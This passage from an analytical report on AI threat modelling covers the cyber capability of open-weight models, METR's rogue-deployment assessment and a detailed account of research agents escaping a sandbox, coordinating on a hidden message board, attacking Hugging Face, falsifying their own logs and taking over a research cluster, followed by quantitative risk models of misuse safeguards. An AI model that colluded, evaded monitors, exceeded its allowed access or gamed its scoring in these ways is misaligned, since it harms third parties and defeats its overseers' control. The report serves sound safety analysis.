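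The length of the lag depends on whether the developer is worried about a model's average performance or its best run. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once, which a model first did about three months before Kimi K3's release. An adversary who can keep trying needs only one success, so the shorter lag is the safer assumption.

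For some skills the lag is longer. In a test of building exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds that the best closed models are still more reliable over long operations, though the gap may be shrinking on some of these operations.

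Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. The institute warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were such large jumps. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), but that model was still well short of Mythos Preview.

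A later test suggests that open-weight models have kept closing the gap. In November 2026, the testing company Vals found that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on two simulated company networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. But Vals gave the models step-by-step instructions, so the results may be weak evidence of how well they would plan an attack alone.

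Attackers may not need the best model for every step. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of using AI for cyber defence, reports that many models near the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones when the surrounding software is well designed. Criminals can also make up for a weaker model with well-designed software. Restricting a model therefore delays them most at the steps where only the strongest models succeed, and a threat model should list those steps.

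### Do attackers use what models can do?

The earlier objection that ability is a poor proxy for risk applies to hacking too. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that evaluators also need to consider whether criminals adopt a model, what they want, and how much damage they can do with it. They applied this reasoning to models used as hacking assistants and judged the risk to be only moderate.

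The ransom example from the beginning of this report shows why adoption matters. Without AI, each attack had a 4% chance of success. Suppose 100 ransom groups each attack ten companies a year, so 40 attacks succeed. An AI agent lets any group that adopts it attack ten times as many companies, without making any single attack more likely to succeed. If two groups adopt the agent, about 47 attacks succeed, and if 25 groups adopt it, 130 do, even though a test of the agent would give the same score in both cases.

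By late 2026, slow adoption of AI agents by attackers was no longer a good reason to expect little harm. Anthropic found GTG-1002's methods in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. There is also useful evidence from outside Anthropic's own service. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, and organisations in several sectors have seen attackers using agents.

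Attackers' motives, such as obtaining secrets or money, have changed less. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Attacks that take less effort can attract people whose motive was previously too weak, and they make smaller victims worth attacking. A developer shouldn't assume that the number of attackers will stay the same just because their goals do.

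The evidence on impact gives Lukošiūtė and Swanda more support. The NCSC said that the recent attacks exploited known weaknesses and that the tools didn't give attackers abilities that ordinary ones lacked. Some attacks did put services out of action or give intruders a foothold. The most prominent suspected case is the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays UK benefits and pensions. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators haven't confirmed this, and payments continued normally.

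Capability scores can also understate risk, for the reasons Lukošiūtė and Swanda give. If most attacks use known flaws, a cheap model that can't find new ones may still do a lot of harm once thousands of people use it. A developer that sets its threshold at finding new flaws wouldn't count that model as dangerous. Anthropic's cases suggest that attackers were already getting substantial help from models below the frontier.

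Nobody has good figures for how much harm AI has added. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. Those totals don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, and the year ended just before the rise the agency has since reported.

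## The AI system as the adversary in loss of control

In a threat model for loss of control, the adversary is an AI system running on the developer's own computers, with whatever access the staff have given it. The developer can therefore establish its abilities much more easily than those of a terrorist group, though it is much harder to establish what the system intends than what such a group does.

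### An adversary that the developer supplies

OpenAI can test its own models as often as it likes, which it can't do with a criminal gang. It also knows most of what belongs in a profile of the adversary, because its staff decide how much computing power an agent gets, which tools it can use and how long it runs. If an agent becomes dangerous, the developer can usually switch it off.

Tests reveal less about what a model will choose to do. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave differently in a situation they didn't cover, and its good behaviour is less reassuring if it can recognise that it is being tested. After an incident, investigators have to work out the motive from records of what the agents did and wrote. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to establish whether the agents tried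 to deceive people, whether copies colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular rounds of training had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

A developer may also run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the danger depends heavily on whether they can share what they find. Suppose an agent must get past three obstacles and has a 1% chance of getting past each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If they share every discovery, so that all of them can move on to the next obstacle once one gets through, the chance is more than 99.9%. Testing one agent at a time would suggest that the danger is negligible, which would be correct only if the agents didn't share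 discoveries.

A larger group of misbehaving agents is also easier to detect. If a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each one, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 700, though this helps only if somebody acts on the warning.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses this adversary inside four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

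METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means and motive correspond to the capabilities and propensity in the *International AI Safety Report*'s conditions for loss of control. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A rogue deployment would need those skills to survive, so judging the threat from coding ability alone would have overestimated it.

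To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' publications and private disclosures, and from cheating in its own tests, and charted each by how far the agent had overstepped its limits and how much it had deceived people. It gave little weight to benchmarks of bad behaviour or to staged demonstrations. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

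Such incidents are better evidence than answers to invented dilemmas, because most come from agents trying to get something done. But the collection, like Anthropic's study of banned accounts, contains only what somebody noticed, so it leaves out any agent that successfully hid its actions.

On opportunity, METR found that the best models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a company that read the reasoning would probably spot a plan to misbehave. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases of misbehavior, though their quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Unlike a model, the researcher could think in private. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the scheme almost immediately. METR concluded that current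 models would find this very hard, but that conclusion will hold only while models do their difficult thinking in text that people can read.

METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It thought they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Those limits depend on the company investigating and treating the matter as urgent. METR also expected that within months rogue deployments would become much harder to remove.

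Any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information, so outsiders can't tell whether another company withdrew. Companies could also remove private details, and METR noted a removal only if it thought the detail was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the result. The companies could not veto the public report, although METR had accepted such a veto in some earlier work.

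METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have published a second report. It has new access at OpenAI, where it will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These assessments can't replace a comparison of four companies because they cover only one, but they include models in training, where the trouble of July 2026 began.

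### The Hugging Face incident as a test of a threat model

A week before METR published its finding, an OpenAI agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Nobody had intended the agents to communicate. Two months later, agents from a related series of runs broke into Hugging Face.

ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the break-in, gives an agent software with a specified flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company was relying on agents working on separate tasks to stay isolated from one another, and on the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that its staff had tested, to keep them off the internet. It also left this evaluation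 out of its misalignment monitoring, which suggests that nobody thought the agents needed watching.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

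OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident don't learn what this means |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
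| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashes a shared internal service | Staff remove the agents' access, rebuild the service and restart the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to agents that have taken over one of its research clusters | OpenAI stops the evaluations and tells Hugging Face |

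These events fit METR's distinction between ordinary and high-priority responses. The clean-up in early July wiped the first message board only as a side effect, and the agents had a new one within days. The response that began on 19 July was far more thorough. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July had stopped all use of the research model. The agents did not keep their foothold once OpenAI did this. One success doesn't show that a company could always do the same, particularly against agents that had prepared for a shutdown.

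The case also shows a gap in the idea of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started these agents and knew they were running, but didn't know what they were doing. A developer that looked only for agents running without permission could have missed agents that had permission to run but used it for another purpose.

### Ability, propensity and safeguards

OpenAI misjudged what the agents could do, what they were inclined to do, and how well its precautions would work. The evidence is stronger for some of these errors than for others.

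The error about ability was partly about individual agents, which combined previously unknown flaws to get past a tested sandbox. It was also about the group, whose ability no test of a single agent would have measured. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information.

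The group's skill had limits. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and during the period the investigators examined, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined it. This is the most striking evidence on propensity, and it shows how readily agents followed their peers once they were in an unauthorised group. It doesn't mean that 90% of all copies of the model would attack a company, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most of them never used the board.

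Their written reasoning supports this. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One hesitated to do unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that had measured only how its model behaves alone wouldn't have known how it behaves when hundreds of copies are urging it on.

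OpenAI could have learned much about this propensity from its own records. It later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed its infrastructure and communicated without permission increasingly often during the run, and that training had reinforced the probing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes this as training that sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training models to work with other agents for legitimate purposes, which some then did where they had no permission.

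The error about safeguards may have been the easiest to avoid. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because it refers to the system that OpenAI was running in late August, after it had studied the incident. An alert also doesn't stop agents by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff received one on 27 June, traced it to the right agents and let them continue.

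Better monitoring would not remove a model's propensity to misbehave. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents, but objects that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms with treating the cause when it calls this "reducing misalignment". If a later model learns to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, the monitor will stop working and the propensity will remain. OpenAI's response also aims at the cause. It is rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It is much harder to check whether that training works than whether a monitor is switched on.

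The independent investigation has its own limits. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how effective the safeguards were. They also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, after OpenAI had lifted safeguards that interfered with the work. They noticed no lies from the model, but they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they aren't confident that they would have detected deliberate deception.

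### Unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's tests

The Hugging Face incident involved one company and mostly one model. Two sets of results from the UK AI Security Institute give some idea of how often agents overstep elsewhere.

In an incident report on its own cyber testing, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 4% and 15%. At the observed rate, a tester who made only ten runs would see no such actions about 42% of the time.

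In the second study, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of the task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will then install.

These rates count completed attacks, so they combine a model's propensity to attack with its ability to succeed. Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the difference could come from ability alone. If both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the rates would have been almost exactly those observed. To measure propensity, a developer would also have to count failed attempts. Completed attacks matter more for the risk of harm, whatever caused the increase.

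Conditions in these tests differed from those in ordinary use. AISI was testing hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways to break into systems. In the simulated study, the testers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. A model that recognised the simulation might also have assumed it was allowed to attack any target, or behaved better than it would outside, so the result could overstate or understate how badly it would behave in real use.

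After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This is good evidence that the July conditions were unusually permissive, although it comes from OpenAI alone.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents. Suppose a model oversteps in 10% of evaluation runs and 0.1% of runs in the product setup. A company that ran 100,000 such tasks a day would have 100 daily incidents. Most everyday tasks aren't nearly impossible hacking problems, so the real rate is presumably far lower, but a developer can't determine it from the hacking tests.

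### What OpenAI assumes now

OpenAI's technical report describes its old controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". The company was mainly concerned about uncontrolled traffic to the internet, rather than agents that would search for weaknesses for days and share them with one another.

OpenAI changed some rules in August and described a wider approach in November. It now has separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. For research, it starts from containment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the details.

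| Question | Before the incident | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can models in training use the internet? | Some tasks allowed it under central controls | Training takes place offline |
| Does anyone watch for misalignment in evaluations? | Not in the ones that led to the incident | Monitors must cover all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What happens if an agent reaches the internet? | On-call staff decided whether to stop the run | The work stops automatically when monitoring detects it |
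| How does OpenAI test containment? | Staff tested and validated the sandbox | Its strongest models try to break out |

OpenAI can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. This helps against fast-moving agents, but slow shutdown wasn't the main problem in July. The new message board existed for eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the run. A rule from August deals more directly with that delay. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the run.

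Testing containment with strong models is the clearest change to the threat model, because it replaces an imagined attacker with something close to the real one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes running such tests with large amounts of computing power. It reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Each finding would have undermined an assumption that OpenAI relied on in July.

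As with other tests of capability, a failed attempt to break out proves less than a successful one, and the best attacker available today is weaker than the model the company is about to train. If the attacking model shares the inclinations of the contained model, it also might not report everything it finds. Adding human testers and models from other companies would reduce that risk, as would planting known weaknesses to see whether the attacking model reports them.

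Containment also can't be the whole answer, because companies train models for people to use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe some unreleased models as harder to control in internal tests. Anthropic has temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Before a model leaves the sandbox, its developer needs evidence about how it will behave outside. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI no longer expects any single method to provide that evidence. In December the company described combining fixed tests, monitoring of real work, and AI auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour. The auditors can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs in real use.

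### Loss of control or cheating on a bad test

Some of the evidence makes the July incident look like an extreme case of cheating on an exam. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of these unsolved tasks could not be solved by permitted means, and OpenAI had given persistent agents a large budget and little encouragement to give up.

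Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and nothing they did at Hugging Face improved their scores.

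Even the agents' attempts at concealment fit this account. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries, apparently only as small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer and never about fooling people. This agrees with METR's earlier finding that agents overstep to complete tasks, with no sign of a plan to gain lasting power.

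The evidence for calling it loss of control is what the agents did, whatever their reasons. They knew they were acting outside their task and continued. Some stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access. For most of this time, nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening.

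OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last such warning. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. That number is one side's claim, and it depends on how much control a company must lose before an incident counts.

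Both accounts can be true, because one describes the motive and the other the result. The agents acted against their developer's intentions, which meets half of the definition used here. It is doubtful that the incident meets the other half, that nobody could readily stop them. They ran freely for eleven days because OpenAI didn't understand what was happening, and it shut them down once it did. So the incident is good evidence that a developer can fail to use the control it has, but much weaker evidence that models can take that control away.

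The impossible hacking tasks in ExploitGym don't fully explain the problem, so a developer can't expect to solve it just by fixing the test. In the first known attempt, on 8 May, an agent in training tried to break through to the internet when it couldn't open the linked files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. The agent that left the first note four days later was missing a protein database. Broken links and missing files are ordinary in office work, so a threat model for deployed agents has to assume that the agents will encounter them.

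It is unclear how far the July agents would have gone. The investigators agreed in advance not to examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't query the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

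## Putting numbers on the risk and scoring the estimates

A developer can study an incident such as the one at Hugging Face to learn what went wrong in that case. To decide how much to spend on preventing the next one, it also needs a rough idea of how often harm will happen and how bad it will be.

Analysts often describe risk in words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the risk of catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. It concludes that more wars between smaller powers are "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm. That phrase describes how likely an increase is but not how large. The increase could be 5% or tenfold, so a developer can't compare it with the cost of a safeguard.

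### From a scenario to a dollar figure

In December 2025 the research non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators published a way to put numbers on such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they estimated

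expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 ransom groups each attack ten companies a year, succeed 4% of the time, and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $40 million a year. An AI agent that raises the chance of success to 12% adds $80 million. If it also lets each group attack twice as many companies, the total reaches $240 million.

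A regulator could set a limit on a figure like this. US aviation rules similarly require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of possible scenarios. They kept nine, ranging from amateurs sending fake emails to a leading state's spies, and used RAND's five categories to describe the attackers. They then estimated each quantity assuming attackers get no real help from AI, using police reports, security companies' data and past cases. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baselines. To test the review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors.

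Next they connected the baseline to what an AI system can do. They took two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws), and ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts how likely the attacker would be to get through a given step if a particular task were the hardest the AI could reliably do. Once the experts have answered for about five levels of difficulty, anyone can use a new model's test score to look up the estimated risk.

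This link is the weakest part of the method. For example, the fake-email scenario depends on how well an AI system can deceive people, but neither set of tasks tests this. The experts had to guess how well a model would write to a company's accountant based on how well it solved hacking puzzles.

### Human experts and simulated ones

The researchers collected estimates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons, and then answer again. The discussion lets people correct misunderstandings, and answering separately makes it harder for one confident person to sway everybody. For each quantity, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were, as a percentage, that the true value lay in that range.

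Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, so the researchers used human experts for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

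They also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare their estimates with the humans'. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step would work were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates were up to 70% lower for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

Gaps of that size multiply, so if the figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. Not every gap was that large, but the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

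Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts may have been too cautious, and they had some clear faults. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could do harder tasks, which makes no sense because the harder level includes everything below it. Unlike the humans, they also didn't become consistently less certain about AI systems that didn't exist yet.

The human experts made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. With only nine experts, each of these two noticeably affected the result.

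### What the cyber models found

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the experts were. Each calculation uses only one expert's values because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing that person's answers with a sceptic's would understate how high the total could go.

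The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. No single one of the four quantities explained the increase in every scenario, so AI seemed to help with both the number and the quality of attacks. It didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, showed a fall in risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers worked out the average from a formula:

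average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $51 million, with an average of $10 million. A simulated expert then estimates that, with AI, the damage is most likely $4 million and lies between $2 million and $12 million. The most likely figure has doubled, but the average has fallen to $5 million because the expert left out the very expensive attacks. Murray and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in several scenarios, so the apparent falls are poor evidence that AI reduces the risk.

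A few very high estimates also pulled the humans' average for total risk above three quarters of their estimates. A developer could report a much lower figure from the same data by choosing the median.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for an increase, partly because the simulated experts thought attackers would fear detection and lack the infrastructure for more attacks. This finding already looks doubtful given Anthropic's case of login tokens stolen from more than 40 companies. A few striking cases can't establish the average, but they suggest that the simulated experts gave too little weight to the number of attempts.

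Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Their baselines also rest on patchy data, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

The method also multiplies a baseline rate, so it works poorly for attacks that have never happened, where the baseline is zero. *Dark Speculation* (2025) tries to address this by writing a catastrophe out as a detailed story and asking insurance underwriters how likely it is and what it would cost. Underwriters are used to pricing rare events, but for a kind of attack nobody has seen, they have no past cases to learn from either.

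### How errors multiply

Suppose an attack has five steps that must all work, and an analyst estimates a 50% chance for each. The estimated chance that the whole attack works is then 3.1%. If the true chance at each step is 70%, the whole attack works 16.8% of the time. A modest error at each step has led the analyst to underestimate the attack's chance of success by a factor of about five.

| Chance at each of five steps | Chance that the whole attack works |
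|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 59% |

Errors don't always build up like this. If the analyst is as likely to be 40% too high as 40% too low at each step, and the mistakes are unrelated, some will cancel and the overall estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about two. The factor of five requires all the mistakes to be in the same direction, which will happen if they have the same cause. For example, testers who gave a model poor tools would underestimate its ability at every step.

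*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that if analysts included the chance of under-elicitation or sandbagging in their models, that chance would outweigh every other quantity, because it affects all the scenarios at once. SaferAI's cyber models leave it out and assume the test scores are correct.

Shared causes can also make the combined estimate wrong even when the estimate for each step is right. Suppose each of the five steps works 50% of the time on average, but success depends on the attacker's skill. Half of attackers are skilled and get through each step 70% of the time, and the other half get through each step 30% of the time. The average chance of completing the attack is then 8.5%, almost three times the 3.1% that comes from multiplying the averages. If the skilled half get through each step 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the chance rises to nearly 30%.

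When an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, shared causes lower the chance of success. Two unrelated routes that each work half the time give a 75% chance that at least one works. If both depend on the same flaw, and so work or fail together, the chance is 50%. An analyst who ignores shared causes will usually underestimate the chance that an attacker completes a long chain of steps and overestimate the chance that at least one of several routes works.

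SaferAI's method deals with part of this. The experts estimate each step assuming the previous one worked, for a stated type of attacker with a stated level of AI. An attacker who has already got into a network is probably better than average, and the experts can allow for that. But the models don't connect the chance of success with the number of attackers, although criminals are likely to copy a method that works. If tripling the success rate in the ransom example also attracted 50% more groups, the harm would increase 4.5-fold instead of threefold.

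Instead of multiplying estimates, one could ask experts directly how much damage they expect. The experts could then account for things the formula leaves out, such as copycats or companies improving their defences. But two experts might picture completely different attacks, and nobody would know why their answers differed. SaferAI argues that narrower questions are easier to answer and reveal where people disagree, though it accepts that splitting an attack into too many parts can leave out routes an expert would have allowed for intuitively.

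I'd ask experts to estimate each step and also to estimate the total directly. If the steps multiply out to $40 million a year but the same experts give a direct estimate of $400 million, either the chain of steps is missing something or the experts haven't thought through what their own estimates imply. Finding out which would be more useful than either number.

### How much misuse safeguards prevent

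The SaferAI models leave out a developer's safeguards, so they can't estimate how much harm those safeguards prevent. The UK AI Security Institute helped develop a model that estimates this, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The model assumes that safeguards slow attackers down and that some attackers will give up before getting past them.

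To measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, a developer pays a red team to try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each person gets and how long they take. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer can test them separately and add the time it takes to get a new account.

Specialists then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much time they are willing to spend, and how the chance of success grows with time. If there are a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the risk is

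a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is simply the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

The red team's results change p(t). Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and would make two a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. If the red team needed another 30 days to get past the safeguards, the attacker's chance of success after 60 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without them.

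In an invented example, 100 people attempt an attack each year. Eighty give up after three months and 20 keep going for a year. Getting past the safeguards doubles the time the work takes.

| | Chance for those who give up after 3 months | Chance for those who keep going for 12 months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |
| AI without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.80 |
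| AI with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.82 |

The safeguards prevent about one successful attack a year, but even with them in place, the model adds about one every two years compared with no AI. A developer that reported only the first figure would make its safeguards sound better than they are. Clymer and colleagues compare the second figure, the remaining added risk, with a limit set in advance.

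AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one way to connect safeguard tests to decisions about releasing a model. Without such a connection, a developer might know that its red team needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak but not whether 40 hours was enough.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order but take longer. Real attackers may go elsewhere, as the reseller's platform in Anthropic's biology cases did. The safeguards stopped Claude from helping, but counting each refusal as misuse prevented would overstate their effect on the world.

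Attackers also share what they find. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request, other attackers don't have to spend the 30 days. The researchers simulated this with example figures and found that the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A developer that responded within a month would act before the risk crossed the limit.

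That reasoning holds only for slow attacks. The token theft took about a day and a half, so a one-month response would have come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem.

They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions could lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer can reduce this danger by running the calculation twice, once with cautious figures and once with best guesses, and publishing both results.

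### Attackers who choose

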